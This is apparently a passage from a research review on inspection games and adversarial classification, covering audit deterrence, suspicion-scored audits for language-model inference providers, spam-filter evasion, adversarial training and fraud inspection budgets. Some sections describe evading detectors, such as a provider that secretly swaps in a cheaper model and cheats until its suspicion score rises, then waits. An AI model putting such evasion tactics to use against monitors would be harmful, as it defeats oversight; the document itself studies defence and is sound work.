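A defender that faces the same attackers every day may not need a formal way to commit. In the small inspection game with a penalty of 12, a defender with a reputation for inspecting 25% of the time loses 0.25 a day. If it quietly stops inspecting, it saves 0.25 a day until the attackers notice. Suppose that nobody trusts its announcements after that, and it loses 1 a day.

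The longer attackers take to notice, the more tempted a defender is to stop the inspections it promised. If the defender values each day 1% less than the one before, stopping benefits it only if attackers take more than about four and a half months to find out. Self-interest can therefore be enough to make a defender keep its promise when its inspections are easy to observe.

Attackers can also misread a period without audits. In *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, Lukyanov (2026) studies a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector's capacity to audit is constrained. A constrained inspector audits at a fixed low rate. A functioning one audits more often and can choose how hard to try, but even its best efforts sometimes produce no audit. The firm sees whether an audit took place, and a detected violation ends the relationship.

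In a two-period example, a firm gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 from a detected one, and an audit detects 98% of violations. The firm is therefore deterred only if it expects an audit at least about 20.4% of the time. A constrained inspector audits 2% of the time. A functioning inspector audits 10% of the time with low effort and 98% with high effort. One firm in 20 always complies.

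| What has happened | Probability that the inspector is constrained | Chance of an audit | Chance of a violation | Chance of an undetected violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 72% | 20.4% | 45.8% | 36.7% |
| A clean audit | 7.1% | 20.4% | 15.3% | 12.2% |
| No audit | 88.7% | 12.9% | 95% | 83.0% |

After one period without an audit, a functioning inspector tries as hard as it can, but firms think they probably face a constrained inspector. Every firm willing to violate does so. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap because greater effort by the inspector no longer restores deterrence.

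The general theorem shows that a long enough run without audits can lead to the trap even in a relationship with no fixed end. In another example, the proof requires a run of 61 periods if the players value each period half as much as the one before, and 9,892 if they value it 99% as much. Runs this long guarantee the trap, but it could begin earlier. The theorem doesn't show that the trap is common, and the paper contains no data on real inspectors.

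Lukyanov also shows that a steadier inspection capacity makes periods without an audit less damaging. For example, one team may audit either 10% or 50% of the time, with equal probability, and another either 25% or 35%, so both average 30%. After five periods without an audit, an observer would expect the first team to audit only about 12% of the time, but the second about 28%. A defender with a fixed average number of inspections may therefore benefit more from guaranteeing a minimum when capacity is low than from adding inspections when it is high.

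This fits regulated firms better than payment fraud. A firm knows when an auditor has visited, but a fraudster whose payment goes through usually can't tell whether anyone inspected it.

### Audit rates that respond to suspicion

Repeated play can also weaken a penalty that looks large enough to deter a single attack. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies providers that are paid to answer queries with a particular language model and could save money by secretly running a cheaper one. Each provider puts down a deposit. A verifier reruns a random share of the queries, and a provider caught cheating loses part of its remaining deposit.

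Suppose the deposit is 1,000, the verifier catches cheating 1% of the time, and each detection takes 20% of the deposit. The expected penalty for cheating is then 2, which just offsets a saving of 2. After one detection, the deposit is 800 and the expected penalty falls to 1.6, but the saving is still 2. After five detections, the expected penalty is about 0.66. A provider that expects to stay long can therefore profit by cheating from the start.

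To rule out constant cheating, the initial expected penalty must exceed the saving by a margin that grows with the length of the relationship. In this example, the margin is 3.8% when the relationship has a 95% chance of surviving each round, but 200% when the chance is 99.9%. Taking the whole deposit at the first detection would solve the problem, but a mistaken audit would then ruin an honest provider.

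Shang and colleagues propose to make the audit rate depend on a suspicion score. The system measures how unusual a provider's output and response times are, and combines these into a signal between 0 and 1. After each round,

new score = (1 − *λ*) × old score + *λ* × latest signal,

audit probability = baseline + *β* × score, up to a maximum of 1.

The parameter *λ* controls how quickly the score reacts, and *β* controls how strongly the audit rate responds to the score. With a baseline audit rate of 1%, *λ* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.2, a provider whose signal averages 0.45 would face an audit rate of about 6.9% after ten rounds and almost 10% in the long run. If it then behaved honestly, its score would fall by a tenth of its current value each round.

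The full mechanism also takes a larger share of the deposit from providers that look dishonest, and keeps the deposit at risk for a while after a provider asks to leave. Shang and colleagues tested it in simulations against two designs with fixed audit rates. In a deliberately difficult setting, it reduced the profit from cheating by 31% to 54%, depending on the provider's strategy. With a basic penalty of 20%, steady cheating still earned 2.9% more than honesty, but this advantage disappeared at 30%.

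Shang and colleagues also calculate that the responsive schedule can cut the required baseline audit rate by a factor of 2.6. That would leave more of a limited budget for suspicious cases. But the formula sets each provider's rate separately, with no cap on the total, so if many scores rose at once, it could require more audits than the verifiers can do.

The schedule works only if cheating changes the signal. Shang and colleagues tested nine pairs of open models, and the signal rose with the share of queries sent to the cheaper model in the pair. A substitute that looked the same on every measure would face only the baseline rate. Their guarantee also covers only providers that cheat at a constant rate. The simulations included providers that cheated periodically or learned from experience, but the proof doesn't cover one that cheats until its score rises and then waits for it to fall.

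### Launderers who learn a fixed threshold

*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) simulates money launderers who adapt to a regulator's decisions. It uses a synthetic IBM data set of 1.4 million transactions over ten days, fewer than 1% of them illicit. The detection models learn from the first eight days, and the launderers adapt during the last two.

In the simulation, the launderer sees which accounts the regulator freezes and infers the score that triggers a freeze. He can then split large transfers into smaller ones or make transfers less often, but larger changes cost him more. The researchers compared a fixed threshold with two versions of a policy that gives banks credit for early and accurate warnings. For each period between the warning and the confirmation of the crime, the credit shrinks by half in one version and by a tenth in the other.

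| Policy | How finely he splits transfers | Frequency of transfers | Loss of detection performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 2.3 | 65% of normal | 13.7% |
| Credit shrinks by half | 1.7 | 78% of normal | 3.9% |
| Credit shrinks by a tenth | 1.2 | 91% of normal | 1.2% |

The last column, averaged over the two days, compares each policy against a launderer who doesn't adapt. It measures how well the model ranks illicit transactions above legitimate ones, not how much money gets through or how many cases staff would have to inspect.

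Ni and colleagues attribute the difference to deterrence, arguing that a launderer who expects early detection gains little by rearranging his transfers. Two simulated days are weak evidence for this explanation. The researchers chose the launderer's adaptation costs and allowed him only two ways to adapt, although they also mention new accounts and different routes in their theory.

Their theoretical comparison is less clear-cut than their simulation. They prove that the loss from using a fixed threshold, compared with the best policy in hindsight, grows in proportion to time, but their upper bound for the time-weighted policy also contains a term that grows this way. That term is 25 times smaller when the credit shrinks by a tenth than when it shrinks by half, but it doesn't disappear in either case.

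## How does this work differ from other research on adversarial classification?

Most research on adversarial classification tries to build classifiers that are hard to fool, and assumes that flagging an attack stops it. That assumption makes sense for a spam filter that moves flagged email to a junk folder. In fraud control, however, a person may still have to open the case, and flagging the attack doesn't stop it if nobody has time to do so.

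### Early games between spammers and filters

Spammers learned to get past the first filters by adding words typical of ordinary email or breaking up suspicious words with punctuation. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modeled this contest as a game. The spammer loses utility for each feature he changes and gains utility if his email gets through. The defender loses utility for each wrong decision and each feature it measures, so it may choose not to measure some of them.

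Their filter uses naive Bayes, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights. Suppose the filter blocks emails that score above 0, and a spammer's email scores 3. He can make any of these changes:

| Change | Drop in score | Cost to the spammer |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "free" | 3 | 5 |
| Misspell "cash" | 1.5 | 2 |
| Add "meeting" | 2 | 1 |

To lower the score by at least 3, the spammer loses least by misspelling "cash" and adding "meeting", for a total loss of 3. He makes these changes if getting the email through is worth more than 3 to him, and otherwise sends it unchanged. With many words, finding the combination with the smallest loss is NP-hard, but Dalvi and colleagues can approximate it quickly by rounding the scores.

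The defender then works out which emails spammers would send after such changes and builds a new filter for those emails. The analysis mostly stops there, after one move by each side. Dalvi and colleagues considered looking for a Nash equilibrium but found the number of possible classifiers far too large. Their defender starts with a filter that ignores the spammer and replaces it after the spammer responds, so it never commits to a policy that takes the spammer's next response into account.

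In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek objected that a spammer doesn't have perfect knowledge of the filter. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and learns more by sending test messages. If the filter adds up word weights, he can start from the message that gets through and make it more like his own spam. He removes every difference from his spam that he doesn't need to get past the filter, then looks for pairs of differences that a single new one could replace. Once neither step works, his message has fewer than twice as many differences as the minimum needed to get through. Lowd and Meek tried this on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. An attacker who could use only 1,000 English words did almost as well as one with 23,000.

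Lowd and Meek study only the attack, so the defender in their model makes no decisions. Vorobeychik and Li later extended the analysis to other types of classifier and, in the same work, examined switching between classifiers at random.

In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011), the defender leads. An email provider chooses a filter, and the spammer takes it into account when writing new messages. An inspection game with commitment has the same order of moves, but the defender commits to inspection probabilities instead of a filter. In *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, Li and Vorobeychik (2018) point out that Brückner and Scheffer's method doesn't work with yes-or-no features, which many spam and malware filters use. They also describe a 2010 model by Liu and Chawla in which the attacker leads and the defender follows.

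### Synonyms and retraining

A spammer who writes "cash" instead of "money" changes two yes-or-no features, one for each word, but his message still means the same thing. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik argue that models which only count changed features therefore underestimate attackers. The problem also arises outside email, since many Unix commands can stand in for one another.

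Simplifying a classifier is risky when attackers can substitute one feature for another. Engineers usually drop features that add little accuracy, but if a spam filter keeps "money" and drops "cash", the spammer can write "cash" instead. Li and Vorobeychik tested four types of classifier against a simulated attacker who could send a limited number of test messages and make limited changes to his original. The classifiers reached their lowest error with more features when the attacker adapted than when he didn't.

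A simple remedy is to treat all interchangeable words as one feature. Li and Vorobeychik also compute a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the defender chooses a linear classifier and many attackers respond. Their model puts budgets on the attackers' tests and changes, but not on the number of cases the defender can flag.

The equilibrium method handles only 10 to 30 features. Li and colleagues therefore developed a retraining method that works with almost any learning algorithm:

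1. Train a classifier on the available data.
2. For each recorded attack, find the best disguise against that classifier.
3. Add the new disguises to the training data, labelled as malicious.
4. Repeat until there are no new disguises to add.

When the loop ends, the training data contain every simulated attacker's best disguise against the final classifier. The classifier's total loss on those data is at least as high as its loss against attackers who adapt, so training that reduces the total loss also limits the loss against those attackers. This guarantee fails if real attackers find better disguises than the simulated ones do.

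The loop usually ended within 5 to 20 rounds. On Enron email with 30 features, it did nearly as well as the equilibrium method and ran much faster. It also differs from the usual practice of retraining a filter after each wave of real attacks, which Li and Vorobeychik call a weak solution because attackers adapt quickly and someone has to label many new cases each time.

### Adversarial training

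Adversarial training applies a similar idea to modern machine learning. Vorobeychik, in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, writes the underlying problem as choosing the model's parameters *θ* to minimise

Σ max loss(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*).

The sum runs over the training cases, each with features *x* and correct label *y*. For each case, the maximum is over every change *δ* up to a fixed size. In practice, the program alternates between finding harmful changes and adjusting the model to withstand them.

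Much of the other research on adversarial classification concerns images, where a change too small for a person to see can make a model misidentify a picture. Limiting the size of a change makes less sense for malware, which has to keep working after its author disguises it. Vorobeychik calls the usual measures highly stylised and attributes many of the differences between fields to research convention. He also notes that adversarial training doesn't depend on how the changes are produced. A developer could generate them with a model of how human attackers behave.

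### Applicants instead of attackers

Strategic classification studies people who change their features to get a favourable decision, such as a college place. Vorobeychik argues that most of its mathematics is the same as in adversarial classification, although researchers in the two fields have used little of each other's work. Researchers in strategic classification often assume that the cost of a change is linear, because this makes the best classifier easier to find.

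One objection to modelling applicants as attackers who maximise the college's error is that they want to be accepted and don't care whether the college makes mistakes. Vorobeychik replies that maximising error only roughly describes what attackers want, and that adversarial training has also worked where the two sides' interests weren't directly opposed. Estornell and colleagues, who model an agency that audits applicants' reports, also describe the interests in their setting as misaligned but not fundamentally opposed.

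Strategic classification raises the question of whether the best rule can give everyone a reason to be honest, which makes little sense to ask about attackers. It can in many economic problems, by a result called the revelation principle, but Vorobeychik cites a proof by Zhang and Conitzer that the principle often fails in classification.

For example, suppose applicants have true scores of 60, 70 or 80 and can inflate them by up to 10 points. A college that wants to admit only those with at least 70 can require a reported score of 80. Applicants with a true 70 then inflate their scores and get in, while those with a true 60 can report at most 70 and are rejected. If the college instead accepted a reported 70 so that applicants with a true 70 could be honest, those with a true 60 would report 70 and get in too. The college can therefore admit exactly the applicants it wants only if those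 with a true 70 exaggerate.

The problem is more like inspection with a limited budget when applicants compete for places. If a college has *k* places and admits the applicants with the highest scores, each applicant's success depends on everyone else's application. Vorobeychik wrote in 2023 that remarkably little research on strategic classification had included such limits, and gave Estornell and colleagues' work on audits as one exception. Two of the 2026 papers on penalties, by Das and colleagues and by Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, also combine strategic behaviour with limited or costly checks.

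### Two suspicious cases and one inspection

Adversarial training calculates a separate loss for each case, based on the worst change an attacker could make to it. The model can classify one case without affecting its decision on any other, so it can flag two suspicious payments at once. But a bank that can inspect only one of those payments has to leave the other uninspected.

Suppose a bank's classifier flags one supplier payment and one private transfer every day, always with the same suspicion score. One of the two is fraudulent. The fraudster gains €6,000 if it is the supplier payment and €4,000 if it is the private transfer, but nothing if the bank inspects it.

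| Inspection policy | Fraudster's best choice | His expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always the supplier payment | private transfer | €4,000 |
| Either one with equal probability | supplier payment | €3,000 |
| Supplier payment 60% of the time | either | €2,400 |

Now suppose the bank makes the classifier more robust, so that no small change to either payment would bring its score below the threshold. The classifier still flags both payments, and the bank can still inspect only one. The two scores are equal, so the bank can't use them to choose which payment to inspect.

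A robust classifier prevents a fraudster from making a suspicious payment look harmless. But if the bank can inspect only some suspicious payments, he may not need to disguise one, because he can switch to another that the bank is less likely to inspect. The best inspection policy depends on how much each type of fraud is worth to him, so *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* treats inspection as a separate decision from classification.

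### A cap on false alarms

Some detection research limits the defender's false-alarm rate rather than its inspection budget. A Neyman–Pearson test detects as many attacks as possible while keeping that rate below a cap. It compares how likely the observed data would be under an attack and under normal use, and raises an alarm when the ratio is high enough. *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (Hu, Chen and Zhu, 2022) adds an attacker who alters the data.

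Their case study uses network records from a 1999 data set. Logins failed in about 97% of the 11,743 intrusions and in 29% of the 13,450 normal connections. If the false-alarm rate were capped at 10%, the detector could flag only a random 34% of failed logins. The table compares the resulting workload with the workload if intrusions doubled.

| | Recorded traffic | Twice as many intrusions |
|---|---|---|
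| Normal connections flagged | 1,345 | 1,345 |
| Intrusions flagged | 3,895 | 7,790 |
| Total alarms | 5,240 | 9,135 |

The cap doesn't count correct alarms, so the detector meets it either way. A team that could inspect only 5,240 cases would have to cut its inspections from 34% of failed logins to 20%, and would detect 19% of intrusions instead of 33%. A penalty for each false alarm, as in the model of Lisý and colleagues, doesn't count correct alarms either.

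Hu and colleagues first let the attacker lead. He intercepts users' messages and decides how to alter them, while the detector applies its usual test without knowing that he exists. He wants to lower the detection rate but incurs a penalty for making the messages differ from the originals. If the detection rate was *d* before he interfered, it becomes

*d*e^(−1/*λ*) / (*d*e^(−1/*λ*) + 1 − *d*),

where *λ* is the weight of the penalty. Applied to a detector that flags every failed login, the formula gives these results:

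| Penalty weight *λ* | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| no interference | 97% | 29% |
| 1 | 91% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 29% |

The false-alarm rate stays the same because the attacker doesn't change normal users' messages. A defender that monitored only this rate wouldn't notice that detection had collapsed.

Unlike a defender that commits to a policy first, this detector can't take the attacker's response into account. It also treats altered messages as genuine, so its losses come partly from this error and not only from moving second. In a second model, the attacker still sends his message first, but the detector accounts for the possibility that he may have altered it. It estimates the probability that the user is normal and raises an alarm only if that probability is below a cap. The cap now limits how likely each alarm is to be false, instead of the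 share of normal users who trigger one.

In the case study, the informed detector did better than the unsuspecting one but worse than a detector that faced no attacker. If altering messages is not penalized, the attacker can make them so uninformative that the detector never raises an alarm, unless normal users are already rarer than the cap. The evidence is narrow, because the study simulates attacks on a single yes-or-no feature and almost half of the connections are intrusions. Neither model limits the total number of alarms.

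| Approach | Who moves first | What the attacker changes | What the defender chooses | Limit on the defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | defender, unaware of the attacker | features, at a cost | classifier and features to measure | cost per feature |
| Lowd and Meek | defender, with a fixed classifier | features, after sending tests | nothing | none |
| Brückner and Scheffer | defender | new emails | prediction model | no inspection budget |
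| Li and Vorobeychik, feature substitution | defender | features, including substitutes | linear classifier | no inspection budget |
| Li and colleagues, retraining | defender | features, at a cost | almost any classifier | no inspection budget |
| Adversarial training | defender | inputs, up to a fixed amount | prediction model | no inspection budget |
| Strategic classification | decision-maker | own features, at a cost | rule for decisions | usually none |
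| Hu and colleagues | attacker | messages, with a penalty | rule for alarms | cap on false alarms |
| *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* | defender | features, with a loss of value | inspection probabilities | inspection budget |

### Combining a robust score with an inspection policy

A defender can use both methods, and how much it gains depends on how the robust classifier changes the attacker's options. Suppose the fraudster in the two-payment example can also make a small transfer worth €3,500, which the classifier doesn't flag. The bank inspects only flagged payments, so he can earn at least €3,500 whatever its inspection policy.

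If a more robust classifier forces the attacker to shrink the fraud to €2,000 before it looks harmless, the small transfer is no longer attractive and the bank can again limit him to €2,400. But suppose the new classifier catches the €3,500 transfer only by flagging all 20 small transfers that the bank sees each day. The bank still has one inspection, now for 22 payments, and can at best limit him to about €3,425.

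Robust models also tend to make more mistakes on ordinary cases. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) estimates when they are still worth using. It assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model and that the robust model is equally accurate on attacks and ordinary cases. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of cases are attacks, the robust model breaks even at 94.05% accuracy. If a missed attack does ten times as much damage as any other error, the break-even accuracy falls to about 86.3%. Raff and colleagues advise most companies against robust models, partly because training one can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary model.

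Their calculation assumes that the defender acts on every alarm. With 100,000 cases a day, a robust model at the 94.05% break-even point would detect about 940 of the 1,000 attacks and raise about 5,890 false alarms. A team that inspected 100 of these roughly 6,830 alarms at random would find about 14 attacks. It could find more by choosing alarms well, but at most 100.

A developer who ignores the inspection budget may even choose the wrong classifier. For example, a bank might have to choose between a narrow classifier that flags 20 payments a day and a broad one that flags 100. An undisguised fraud is worth 10 to the fraudster if it isn't inspected, but both classifiers flag it. Disguising the fraud to avoid a flag reduces its value to 4 under the narrow classifier and 2 under the broad one. If the bank could inspect every flagged payment, the broad classifier would therefore be better.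 With only 20 inspections a day, the bank can check everything the narrow classifier flags, which limits the fraudster to 4. It can check only a fifth of what the broad one flags, so an undisguised fraud is worth 8 on average. The broad classifier is better only if the bank can make more than 60 inspections a day.

The bank could avoid this mistake by choosing the classifier and the inspection policy together, or by using a separate classifier that kept enough detail for the policy to use. If the classifier passed on the features of all 100 payments along with their scores, the bank could decide to inspect only the 20 that the narrow classifier would have flagged. In the two-payment example, a bank that saw only the equal scores would have to inspect each payment half the time. To reduce the fraudster's gain from €3,000 to €2,400, it would need to know which payment is which.

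Scores from a retrained classifier need to be corrected before the inspection program uses them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 training cases are attacks and retraining adds four disguised versions of each. The share of malicious cases in the training data rises from 1% to 4.8%, although attacks are no more common than before. The program needs the real probability that a case is malicious, and its best-response constraints already account for disguises. Uncorrected scores would make it overestimate the losses from attacks relative to those from false alarms.

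Designing the classifier and the inspection policy separately lets a bank change the policy without retraining the classifier. A joint method would have to solve a harder problem. The exact method for robust classifiers already scales poorly beyond 30 features, and an inspection budget would link the decisions on all the cases.

Vanderschueren and Verdonck report higher profits for their ranking model, which supports taking the budget into account during training. However, their fraudsters don't adapt, and the comparison doesn't include a separately optimised inspection policy. A direct test would give both designs the same data, the same number of inspections and an attacker who responds to each, then measure the losses from uninspected attacks.
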